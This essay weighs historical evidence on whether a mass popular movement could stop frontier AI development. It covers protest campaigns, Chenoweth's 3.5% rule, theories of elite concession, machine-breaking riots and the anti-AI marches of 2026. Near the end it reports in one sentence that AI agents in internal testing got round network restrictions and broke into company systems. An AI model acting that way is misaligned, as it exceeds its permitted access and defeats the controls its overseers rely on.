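# Could a mass popular movement stop frontier AI development? The evidence from history

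## What it would mean for a movement to stop frontier AI

Frontier AI development is the training of artificial intelligence systems more capable than any that exist. Engineers train a system by running it over enormous quantities of text, code and other data while a procedure adjusts its internal settings until it does useful work. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do this at the frontier, because it takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Some researchers and campaigners want it stopped, mostly because they fear systems that people cannot control. Lately a few of the people in charge have come close to agreeing. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported. Aligning a system means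 making it do what people intend.

Most of the evidence on whether a mass popular movement could stop frontier AI comes from earlier campaigns against nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons, genetically modified (GM) crops and supersonic airliners. These were all elite projects, meaning costly undertakings that a state or large companies want and that much of the public has had no say in.

### What frontier AI depends on

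Public dislike can halt a training run only by making something the run needs unavailable, and a run needs fairly few things.

A developer's chips determine its *compute*, the amount of computation available to it. Suleyman's *Containment for AI* (2024) estimates that the compute used to train large models grew a billionfold over ten years. According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from the research group AI Impacts, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, and compute on this scale is expensive and easy to track. The chips sit in data centres, which need land and planning consent and cannot be moved once built. Data centres also need electricity, and so a grid connection that a utility or regulator can refuse. Investors and parent companies supply the money, well before a new system earns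 any of it back.

Frontier AI also depends on researchers, who can resign, strike or refuse particular work. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who favours a pause, described them as "just a few thousand researchers, in just a few cities" in a comment on Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023).

Official permission is the most loosely defined item. It includes building consents, export licences for chips, and the absence of a law against training. Each permit is a veto point, a stage where an opponent can block a project. Even a voluntary slowdown may need government approval. Herrera (2026) reported in *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* that AI executives have suggested companies could otherwise break US antitrust law by agreeing to slow down.

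These pressure points all affect the development of new systems much more than they affect existing ones, because a finished model is software and easy to copy. AI Impacts also concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than work on other emerging technologies, and that better algorithms could reduce the compute a developer needs. It argues that a long pause would drive away the money and talent that produce better algorithms. This is plausible, but it assumes that a pause is already in force.

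### Four degrees of stopping

The word "stop" can refer to very different outcomes. When company heads were discussing a pause in September 2026, Herrera found it unclear whether they meant a complete moratorium (a temporary ban) or only a slowdown, and how anyone would monitor it. This section distinguishes four degrees of stopping.

A *delay* means the work happens later than planned. In September 2011 the scientists behind SPICE, a project on spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, postponed their outdoor trial to allow more public discussion. A *local cancellation* means one project ends in one place. A Harvard team cancelled a balloon test over northern Sweden, part of a similar project called SCoPEx, after the Indigenous Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected. A *national abandonment* means one country gives up a technology. Sweden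 was capable of building nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally dropped its programme in 1968. A *worldwide halt* means everyone stops. The nearest example is CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that destroy ozone, which governments agreed to cut in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and to cut further in 1990.

For AI, a delay might put off the next training run by a few months, and a local cancellation might move a data centre to the next state. National abandonment would leave companies in other countries still working on frontier AI. For anyone who fears that a single uncontrolled system could kill everybody, only the fourth degree is enough. But a lower degree can lead to a higher one. SPICE's postponement, for example, had become a cancellation by April 2012.

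### Suleyman's case that technology always spreads

The best-known argument that none of this can work for long comes from Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind before he went to Microsoft. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Bhaskar, counts 24 general-purpose technologies before the present wave of AI and synthetic biology, meaning technologies that spawn other inventions and spread through the whole economy. Nearly every foundational technology, they write, gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads, a pattern they call "a single, seemingly immutable law." Suleyman's 2024 essay gives figures for two of these technologies. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in eight years, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines.

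On this account, resistance only delays a technology. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's shoguns shut the world out for almost 300 years, but both countries ended up with the technology anyway. Suleyman grants that nuclear weapons are an exception, but a "very partial and uneasy" one, given the thousands of warheads still deployed and the record of near-accidents. The book also argues that powerful AI is worth so much, commercially and strategically, that no state or company will give it up alone, which makes moratoriums "unlikely". It adds that moratoriums would be dangerous, because technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse.

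He holds this less firmly than the summary suggests. The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". By containment he means the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down a technology. Suleyman writes that he wants nothing more than to be proven wrong. He told the radio programme Marketplace (2023) that he had grown more worried while researching the book, because he found so few examples of people saying no to a technology. By 2024 he was calling for "mass global movements" and a society able, in the extreme case, to refuse a technology, though he still described the aim as keeping AI under control rather than stopping it. His remark to Axios in 2026 goes further, but it concerns what companies ought to do, and he could believe that while still expecting them to carry on.

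### Harrison's reply

Charlie Harrison wrote *Efficacy of AI Activism* during a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance, and took its subtitle, "Have We Ever Said No?", from Suleyman's question. Harrison's answer has two parts. The first is that even if every technology eventually spreads, a society may hold out for a year, a decade or three centuries, and a short pause could matter a great deal if it came at the right moment.

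The second part is choosing which historical cases to compare with AI. Harrison grants that AI may be a general-purpose technology like electricity, but argues that we can learn little from electricity about restraining AI. Tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a handful of multi-billion-dollar companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. So Harrison looks for cases with similar drivers (who builds the technology, and how much money, prestige and military advantage it offers) and similar motives for restraint, above all fear of catastrophe. The cases are geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and GM crops.

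For each case, Harrison estimates a counterfactual effect, which is the probability of the outcome with the protest minus its probability without the protest. If Europe had an 80% chance of halting new GM crops with protests and a 40% chance without them, the effect would be 40 percentage points. "Protest" here includes open letters and public advocacy as well as marches.

| Outcome | Degree of stopping | Harrison's estimate (percentage points) |
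|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx balloon test dropped | Local cancellation | 30–60 |
| SPICE trial dropped | Local cancellation | 10–30 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops, late 1990s | Delay, then near-abandonment | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2011–2023 | National abandonment | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | National abandonment | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | National abandonment | 1–15 |
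| First domestic bans on CFCs, late 1970s | National abandonment | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | Worldwide halt | 1–10 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | Limits only | 20–40 |
| The arms treaties that followed | Limits only | 5–15 |
| Tighter UK climate policy, 2019 | Limits only | 40–70 |

Harrison did not sort the cases by how much was stopped. Sorted that way, the estimates mostly fall as the degree of stopping rises. The two highest ranges are for a set of climate targets and a single balloon test, while the one entry that comes near a worldwide halt has the lowest upper bound in the table. The GM moratorium is an exception to this pattern, so it deserves a close look.

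These figures are one person's judgements. Harrison reports spending two to four hours on each case and having taken part in several AI protests. Harrison calls the ranges confidence intervals, but they are not based on data or sampling.

The share of successes due to protest also depends on how likely success was without it. If protest raised the probability of success by ten points, from 5% to 15%, about two-thirds of successes would be due to protest, but if the rise was from 85% to 95%, only about a tenth would be. Harrison's ranges do not distinguish these cases.

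Readers found other problems with the post. The original version subtracted the probability of the outcome without protest from 100%, as if protest had made the outcome certain. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician, pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain to, so the method overstated the influence of protest by an unknown amount. Harrison edited the post. Michael Dello noted that people were already using nuclear weapons, CFCs and GM crops when they turned against them, whereas the first use of a sufficiently powerful AI might be irreversible. That leaves geoengineering as the closest match, and Harrison concedes that universities, which ran both experiments, are probably easier to shame than large companies that have already invested in a project.

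Mikhail Samin objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that policymakers saw as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that this was too strong. A 2010 law extending the life of Germany's reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to the energy companies, and some Swedish politicians had thought the bomb uniquely important to their country's security. The Swedish example is a fair answer to the strategic point, but Harrison's answer on money is weaker now, because the original post valued OpenAI at around $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion, and both are now worth many times more.

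### Hindsight and selection

Like Harrison, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has found cases of restraint. He described dozens in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), from a Soviet forerunner of the internet to most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered. Elsewhere he has said that his running list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis. Public pressure played a part in only a few. Maas is also cautious about the prospects for restraint in AI, where several features that helped in the past are weak or absent, such as a long wait before any profitable use and a single institution in charge.

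His essay is most useful on why such cases are easy to misread. Once a state has dropped a promising technology, people tend to conclude that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced ahead with it if it had been workable. The Boeing 2707, an American supersonic airliner, shows how hard it is to tell whether that is true. The US government had put more than $1 billion into it when the Senate cut the funding in 1971. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied for the cut, but the aircraft also had severe technical problems and rising costs, and Harrison left it out of the main cases partly for those reasons. That may be sound judgement, or it may be hindsight. Participants' accounts do not always settle such questions either. SPICE's lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent, not on the campaigners.

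Someone collecting examples of restraint will also be tempted to make the opposite mistake, crediting culture or protest with an outcome that engineering limits would have produced anyway. Maas's examples include the electric car of the 1900s, which lost out partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but also had poor batteries.

The other trap is selection. Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have helped to restrain a technology, so every case in the table ends in some restraint, and the table can't be used to calculate a success rate. That would require a list of campaigns drawn up before anybody knew how they ended, including the ones that failed. People remember famous victories but mostly forget quiet defeats. One commenter, writing as EcologyInterventions, suspected a bias in the opposite direction as well, since campaigns that win quickly are soon forgotten,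 while losing ones drag on in public view. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Suleyman's evidence has the same weakness to a greater degree. A technology counts as "general-purpose" only once it has spread through the economy, so his list of 24 could not include one that people had stopped early.

Samin thought the right comparison for AI was the railways, which companies built despite protests. Harrison wasn't sure, but replied that the railways might make an interesting case study.

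## How mass unrest puts pressure on rulers

Harrison's table contains only successes, but political scientists have compiled a list of attempts to bring down governments that includes the failures. These attempts are the clearest cases of *mass political upheaval*, meaning popular action large enough to threaten a government's hold on power or its ability to carry out its plans. Campaigners' ideas about how many protesters a movement needs also come from them.

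### Counting uprisings

The best-known list of resistance campaigns, in Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's article *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), covers 323 armed and unarmed campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It includes only campaigns that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved everything it had demanded within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A movement that won a new law or drove out one minister would be counted as a failure or left out.

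Unarmed campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and armed ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap largely to size. People can join a march or a strike much more easily than a guerrilla band, so unarmed campaigns recruit more of them, from a wider range of backgrounds. A large and varied crowd can stop work in many places at once. It probably also includes relatives and neighbours of soldiers and police officers, who may hesitate to fire on it. Officials and business owners who have supported the government start to doubt that it will last, and some of them open negotiations or change sides. Rulers depend on other people to collect taxes, run trains and make arrests, so their position weakens when enough of those people stop cooperating.

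Alexei Anisin objected that the data omit both failed unarmed uprisings and successful armed revolutions, according to the *3.5% rule* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Both omissions would make unarmed campaigns look better by comparison. Chenoweth has since released several corrected versions of the data, and Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrected tables for their 2011 book on the same subject as recently as April 2026. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government already looks weak, a problem that corrections can't remove. The Commons Library, an online archive for campaigners, reports Chenoweth's later finding that armed and unarmed campaigns both win less often now, as governments have adapted to them.

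### The 3.5% rule

The 3.5% rule came from the same data. The political scientist Mark Lichbach had suggested in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995) that no government could survive the active opposition of 5% of its people, and Chenoweth set out to test the idea. For each campaign, Chenoweth took the largest number of people observers counted at a single event, usually a mass demonstration, and divided it by the country's population. For armed campaigns, Chenoweth used the largest number of fighters instead. Chenoweth found that no campaign above 3.5% had failed.

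Chenoweth presented the result in a 2013 talk, and activists adopted it as a target. *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) quotes one organiser who said it had become "kind of a golden rule." In the United States, which has about 342 million people, 3.5% would be roughly 12 million people at one event. No protest against AI has come anywhere near that size.

The threshold depends entirely on the largest campaign in the sample that failed. Few campaigns get that big, so the rule always rested on a small number of cases. One larger failure would be enough to break it, and two are now known.

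In December 1962 an armed movement in Brunei, a British-protected sultanate, revolted against a plan to merge the sultanate into the new federation of Malaysia. The rebels had perhaps 4,000 fighters in a population of under 100,000. British troops arrived from Singapore and broke the revolt within days. The other failure is Bahrain's pro-democracy movement of 2011 to 2014. Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, accepts that it failed decisively even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak.

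Both rulers could call on soldiers who had no relatives in the crowd. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to Bahrain in March 2011, when, according to Yom and Gause (2012), a social revolution nearly succeeded there. Both rulers also had oil. Pinckney (2020) explains in *Curving the Resource Curse* why oil and gas income should help a ruler by making it harder to mobilise the public, split the elite or win over the security forces. Chenoweth now describes the rule as a tendency.

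Chenoweth's other cautions matter more to campaigners. Most unarmed movements that won never reached 3.5%. Organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers, and they often bring out the large crowds. In the historical cases, the protesters were usually a small part of a much larger group of supporters. Organisers can now gather a large crowd through social media without years of groundwork. Nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately aim for 3.5%.

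### Why ending a technology is a different demand

Chenoweth also warns that the rule may not apply to movements with other goals, and there are good reasons to think this includes movements to end a technology.

When soldiers and officials stop obeying, a government has more or less fallen. But an AI training run could continue even if the police refused to clear protesters from a square. Stopping the run directly would take defections among engineers, investors and grid operators.

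A halt to frontier AI would also have to last. A government can lift a ban once the protests end, whereas a dictator who has fled seldom returns. Chenoweth and Stephan judged each campaign by what it had achieved within a year of its peak, so a halt that collapsed after eighteen months would still count as a success. Even if a movement brings down a government, the next one may want to keep the data centres.

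Popular leverage might decline as AI improves, because strikes hurt only when somebody needs the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces so much labour that people lose their influence over the economy and the state. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology is full of organised resistance and counter-mobilisation by movements' opponents. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to provoke upheaval before the technology arrives. If both are right, mass action could work only early on, when fewer people have felt any harm.

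However, the rule's threshold is too high for stopping a project. Rulers lose far less by giving up a project than by giving up office, so it should take less pressure to make them drop a project. The nuclear freeze rally in New York in June 1982 drew around a million people, less than half of one per cent of the US population, and Harrison thought the freeze movement had a substantial effect on Reagan. A few groups were enough to stop the Harvard balloon test.

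### When conceding is cheaper than a revolt

So the size of the crowd has to be set against the price of what it wants. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on that comparison in papers of 2000 and 2001. They wanted to know why an elite that controls the state would ever share power with people whose aims it opposes, and their answer was the threat of revolution. In a much simplified form, rulers concede when

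*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a successful revolt if they refuse, *L* is what they would lose in one, and *C* is the cost of the concession.

Suppose a government values what it would lose in a revolution at 1,000 units and sees a 5% chance of one if it refuses protesters' demands. Its expected loss from refusing is 50 units. If the protesters want a planned data centre moved away from their town, and the government would lose only 10 units by moving it, it will agree. If they instead want an end to frontier AI development, which the government values at 600 units because it expects AI to decide which countries dominate the next century, it will refuse unless the chance of revolution exceeds 60%. If it thinks falling behind in AI would be as bad as a revolution, it will refuse however likely a revolution is.

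This version assumes that conceding removes the danger completely. If the protesters are also angry about wages, moving the data centre might cut the chance of revolt only from 5% to 4.5%. That reduction is worth 5 units to the rulers, half of what they lose by moving it. Rulers can also choose repression, and will tend to do so when they expect to lose less by it than by conceding or risking revolt.

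Because all three quantities are the rulers' own estimates, a movement can change the answer in more than one way. It can raise *p* by bringing out larger crowds. It can also lower *C* by persuading the government that the project is less valuable than it thought, or that it endangers the government itself. The second route may be more promising for AI, since a president who feared losing control of an AI system would need little pressure from protesters.

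Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the threat of revolution is temporary because crowds are hard to assemble and don't stay together. People expect rulers to take back a tax cut or a wage rise once the threat has passed, so promising one may not calm them. The right to vote is more convincing because it gives people a lasting way to defend what they have won. By this reasoning, a pause in AI training announced under pressure is a weak concession. A law that gave an independent body the power to refuse each new training run would be closer to granting the vote, although a later parliament could repeal it.

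### A test on Britain's Reform Act of 1832

Economists usually test this theory indirectly, because fear of revolution is difficult to measure. Britain in 1830 is an unusually good test case. At most 3% of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no MPs of their own. The Whigs wanted limited electoral reform, and the Tories opposed it. Then, from August 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money, often after sending threatening letters in the name of the mythical "Captain Swing". Most of this unrest happened between two general elections, the second of which, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform.

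In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of seats that reformers won there by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier election results and local conditions. Across England, the reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots, though the rise they estimate from the riots, from 42.9% to 48.1%, is closer to two-fifths of it. Their other statistical methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole increase.

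The riots do not predict how the same places voted in 1830, before the unrest peaked, which is evidence that they did not simply break out where people were already turning towards reform. The riots also spread along the main roads from the village of Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck could use walking time from Sevenoaks to isolate the part of the rioting unrelated to local politics. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect on how a place voted, which suggests that voters reacted to what they had seen for themselves.

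Frightened property owners voted for reform because they were afraid of who might lead the labourers next. France had just overthrown its king, and a letter in the *Morning Post* imagined Captain Swing as "a Statesman of the first class", using the riots to bring in universal suffrage. A modest reform might separate the radical politicians from the rural poor.

This is strong support for the theory, but it offers little encouragement to anyone hoping to stop something that rulers want. The Whigs had favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them, so *C* was low and perhaps negative. The rioters themselves had mostly wanted better wages and winter work. The Act widened the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6% but left out farm labourers, whose riots the Whig government had meanwhile put down by force. The unrest helped to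 pass a reform that one party already favoured and that benefited people other than the rioters. Unrest over AI and jobs could similarly lead governments to offer retraining or income support while training runs continue.

The 1831 election was only one of several points at which reform could have failed. In March 1831 the first bill passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role in that vote. Violence in towns had some influence on MPs, but violence in the countryside had none, so the riots that swayed rural voters seem not to have swayed their MPs. Urban unrest mattered again in May 1832, after the House of Lords had blocked the bill and the prime minister, Earl Grey, had offered to resign. Following riots in the industrial towns,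 the king promised to create enough new lords to pass it.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that, as in Britain, credible threats of revolution led rulers to reform early in other parts of nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. In all of this evidence, however, rulers conceded a share of political power, and none of it concerns a technology.

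### Two waves of machine-breaking

The Swing riots were also a revolt against a machine, the second in Britain in twenty years. In the earlier revolt, between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, known as Luddites, wrecked the knitting frames, shearing machines and power looms that they blamed for low pay and lost work. Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers into the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Some employers raised wages for a while, but the textile industry went on mechanising.

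The Swing rioters targeted threshing machines, which separate grain from its husk. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with threshing machines and 13.6% of parishes without them.

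Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether threshing machines caused unrest or had spread in places that were restless for other reasons. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, but they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830. Caprettini and Voth estimate from this that each extra machine led to more than six extra riots. That figure is probably too high, because most machines were never advertised, so each recorded machine stands in for several others. The evidence that machines caused unrest is still convincing.

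The army put down these riots too, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But many farmers gave up their machines, and Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective of all the century's machine-breaking movements in *Captain Swing* (1969). An earlier working paper of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. Caprettini and Voth's published article does not repeat that finding, so it deserves less weight than the rest. Threshing machines eventually came back, so the riots only delayed them.

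The inequality suggests why farmers yielded and mill owners mostly did not. A mill owner had a lot of money invested in his machines, and soldiers could guard the building that held them. A farmer saved something on winter wages by using machines, but paid part of it back in the local tax that supported unemployed labourers. His haystacks were also easy to burn at night, so he risked more by keeping the machines than he lost by giving them up. Some Norfolk magistrates even advised farmers to stop using them, and the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reprimanded magistrates for giving way like this. Frontier AI companies resemble the mill owners much more than the farmers, since they have huge sums invested in a small number of sites that are easy to guard.

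Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work, as in remote ones. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive. They point out that later automation was mostly gradual and affected only a small part of the workforce at a time, whereas threshing machines took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties. Rapid AI job losses concentrated in a few regions would be more like the losses of 1830.

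### Rulers who banned machines themselves

Some rulers acted against new machines before a movement had time to grow. Marx collected several examples in *Capital* (1867), most of them involving the ribbon loom, which let one worker weave several ribbons at once. Riots by ribbon weavers forced the town council of Leiden to prohibit it. Cologne banned it in 1676, the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and Hamburg's senate had one burned in public.

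Acemoglu and Robinson describe a later case in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). Francis I of Austria banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 because he did not want poor workers gathering in his capital, and he opposed railways because he feared they would bring revolution. He thought the technology itself made revolt more likely, so giving it up seemed safer.

These rulers expected little from the machines. Ribbon looms made money for merchants, but the weavers they displaced had guilds and could riot, so the authorities had almost nothing to lose by banning the looms. Few governments expect so little from AI in 2026. A government that came to see AI as a threat to its own survival might act more like Francis, without needing protests by 3.5% of its population to persuade it.

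The bans could last a long time. Francis lifted his ban on factories after nine years. An emperor renewed the ban on ribbon looms in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the looms until 1765.

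## Whether a mass movement against AI is forming

In June 2025 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, found no mass movement against AI. Its article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), says such a movement would need a shared grievance, leaders, money and a story that joins separate complaints together. A *trigger event*, which is sudden and visible, such as an accident, can then bring in many new people, though it mostly swells groups that already exist, as the Chernobyl disaster did for the anti-nuclear movement. The movement also needs openings in the political system. Political scientists call the features of a system that help or hinder a movement in being heard and in blocking policy its *political opportunity structure*.

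In mid-2025 there was little sign of a mass movement against AI. Hollywood writers and actors had gone on strike over it in 2023, and Google employees had pushed the company out of a Pentagon drone project, but each protest concerned its own particular harm, and most people liked their chatbots. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report for Social Change Lab, found a small movement split between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. It estimated the movement's funding at less than 0.1% of the money going into AI. Campaigners have since founded several new organisations, and something like a trigger event occurred in September 2026, but their crowds are still small.

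### What people tell pollsters

Polls show widespread discontent over AI. In *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey of British opinion, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. The campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) polled 1,004 likely American voters in March, and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), at least for now.

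That is close to support for a pause, but a voter could want superintelligence banned and still see no reason to stop the next chatbot. The poll also came from a campaign, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Americans chose human control over speed by eight to one, but in a real political contest they would also hear from opponents about the medicines, jobs or military advantage they might lose.

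*UK Compass* reports that people who favour regulation are more likely to vote and to be politically active than people who don't, which should encourage campaigners. But since 85% want stronger laws, the comparison group is small, and it may consist largely of people who take little interest in politics.

Two surveys from King's College London come a little closer to measuring behaviour. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that 42% of the 2,055 British adults Deltapoll questioned in June deliberately limited how much AI they used, mostly because of privacy and security. Some of them were positive about AI, and using a chatbot less is easy and doesn't stop a training run. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported the other survey, in which 48% said they would rather avoid AI and one in five thought it would lead to civil unrest, though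 expecting unrest doesn't mean planning to join it. Local votes on data centres come closer to testing whether people will act against AI, but a voter can reject a data centre without having any view about AI training.

### The marches of 2026

PauseAI, an international group, has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in frontier AI development. Two people turned up to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. One of them, Joseph Miller, now runs PauseAI UK, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

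On 28 February 2026 PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns for legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described a mixed crowd. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, three picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI companies were copying their work, and many marchers brought up data centres and water.

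In the United States, a nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised a walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national trade unions had launched the nonprofit only in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that protesters rallied across 50 cities and college campuses for a pause in AI development, so that the public and Congress could set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including environmental groups (the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch), women's groups (the Women's March, UltraViolet), youth groups (Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow), the consumer group Public Citizen and a trade union, National Nurses United. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, campaign mainly about AI.

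The two London groups led separate marches in the autumn. PauseAI's march on 21 November called for a moratorium on advanced AI, and most of the marchers interviewed in Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) talked about extinction or losing control. Pull the Plug organised the March Against the Machines on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion. The march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and democratic oversight but not a pause, and invites people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. *Socialist Worker*, the paper of a British far-left party, covered the day in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), and Mills (2026) gave a short account on an AI news site in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

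| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer, as an estimate |
| 28 February | The same march and the assembly after it | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug |
| 20 October | Freeze AI Now, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November | PauseAI, London | "Hundreds" | Anadolu |
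| 21 November | The same march | Around 1,000 | Mills, without saying who counted |
| 5 December | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | "Hundreds" | Socialist Worker and Mills |

None of these figures comes from the police. The two for 21 November may not conflict by much, since "hundreds" could include 900, but the higher one has weak support. Mills also writes that PauseAI called the event its largest rally to date, so the number may have come from PauseAI too.

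Even if the figure of 1,000 is right, turnout at the largest London march has a little more than tripled since February. If it kept tripling every nine months, a march would reach 3.5% of Britain's population, about 2.4 million people, in a little over five years. Movements seldom grow so steadily, and stopping a project should take fewer people than toppling a government. But a marcher in November told Anadolu that AI could pass human level and reach superintelligence within a year or two, in which case five years would be much too long.

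Miller has drawn hope from the British campaign against slavery, which he says changed public opinion very quickly. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the campaign took two decades to get from its founding committee in 1787 to the Act that banned the slave trade in 1807, and about three more to end slavery itself.

On its website, Irreplaceable compares its walkout with the nuclear freeze rally of 1982, but that rally brought a million people to one place, while the walkout consisted of small rallies in many places. The spread has some value because organisers can return to the same towns and campuses. Small, scattered rallies are also typical of a two-month-old organisation, so October was probably too early to judge it.

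### September's trigger, and others that might come

In a 2025 article, Social Change Lab suggested four events that could set off a movement: an autonomous weapon going disastrously wrong, a catastrophic AI decision in a field such as health care, sudden mass unemployment, or a data breach affecting millions. Something resembling the first may have happened in 2026, when a strike during the war on Iran hit a primary school in Minab. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) put the number of children killed at 175 and linked the strike to the software company Palantir.

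The response from anti-AI campaigners was modest. Pull the Plug stuck posters on OpenAI's London office to protest against AI-powered warfare, and some British MPs urged the government to halt a contract with Palantir. Part of the reason may be that it was unclear how far AI was to blame, whereas after Chernobyl there was no doubt that a reactor had exploded. Even the Contentious Politics of AI Network called Palantir and the US government only "seemingly" responsible.

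Warnings from inside the companies did bring people in. In July, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace four days later.

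PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, Foot reported, and its supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) gave Hubinger's figure as he had stated it, but Foot's story brought the deadline forward to the end of this decade. Some new members may therefore have joined over a more alarming claim than the one Hubinger made.

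Coxon's and Hubinger's words had the effect expected of a trigger event, sending people to an organisation that already existed, but they did much less to raise turnout. If 20,000 people signed up, the minimum that "tens of thousands" can mean, then the 1,000 marchers in November amounted to one for every twenty sign-ups, and some of those marchers had been members for years. Attention to such warnings can also fade. Social Change Lab noted that the news soon moved on after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke of the end of humanity.

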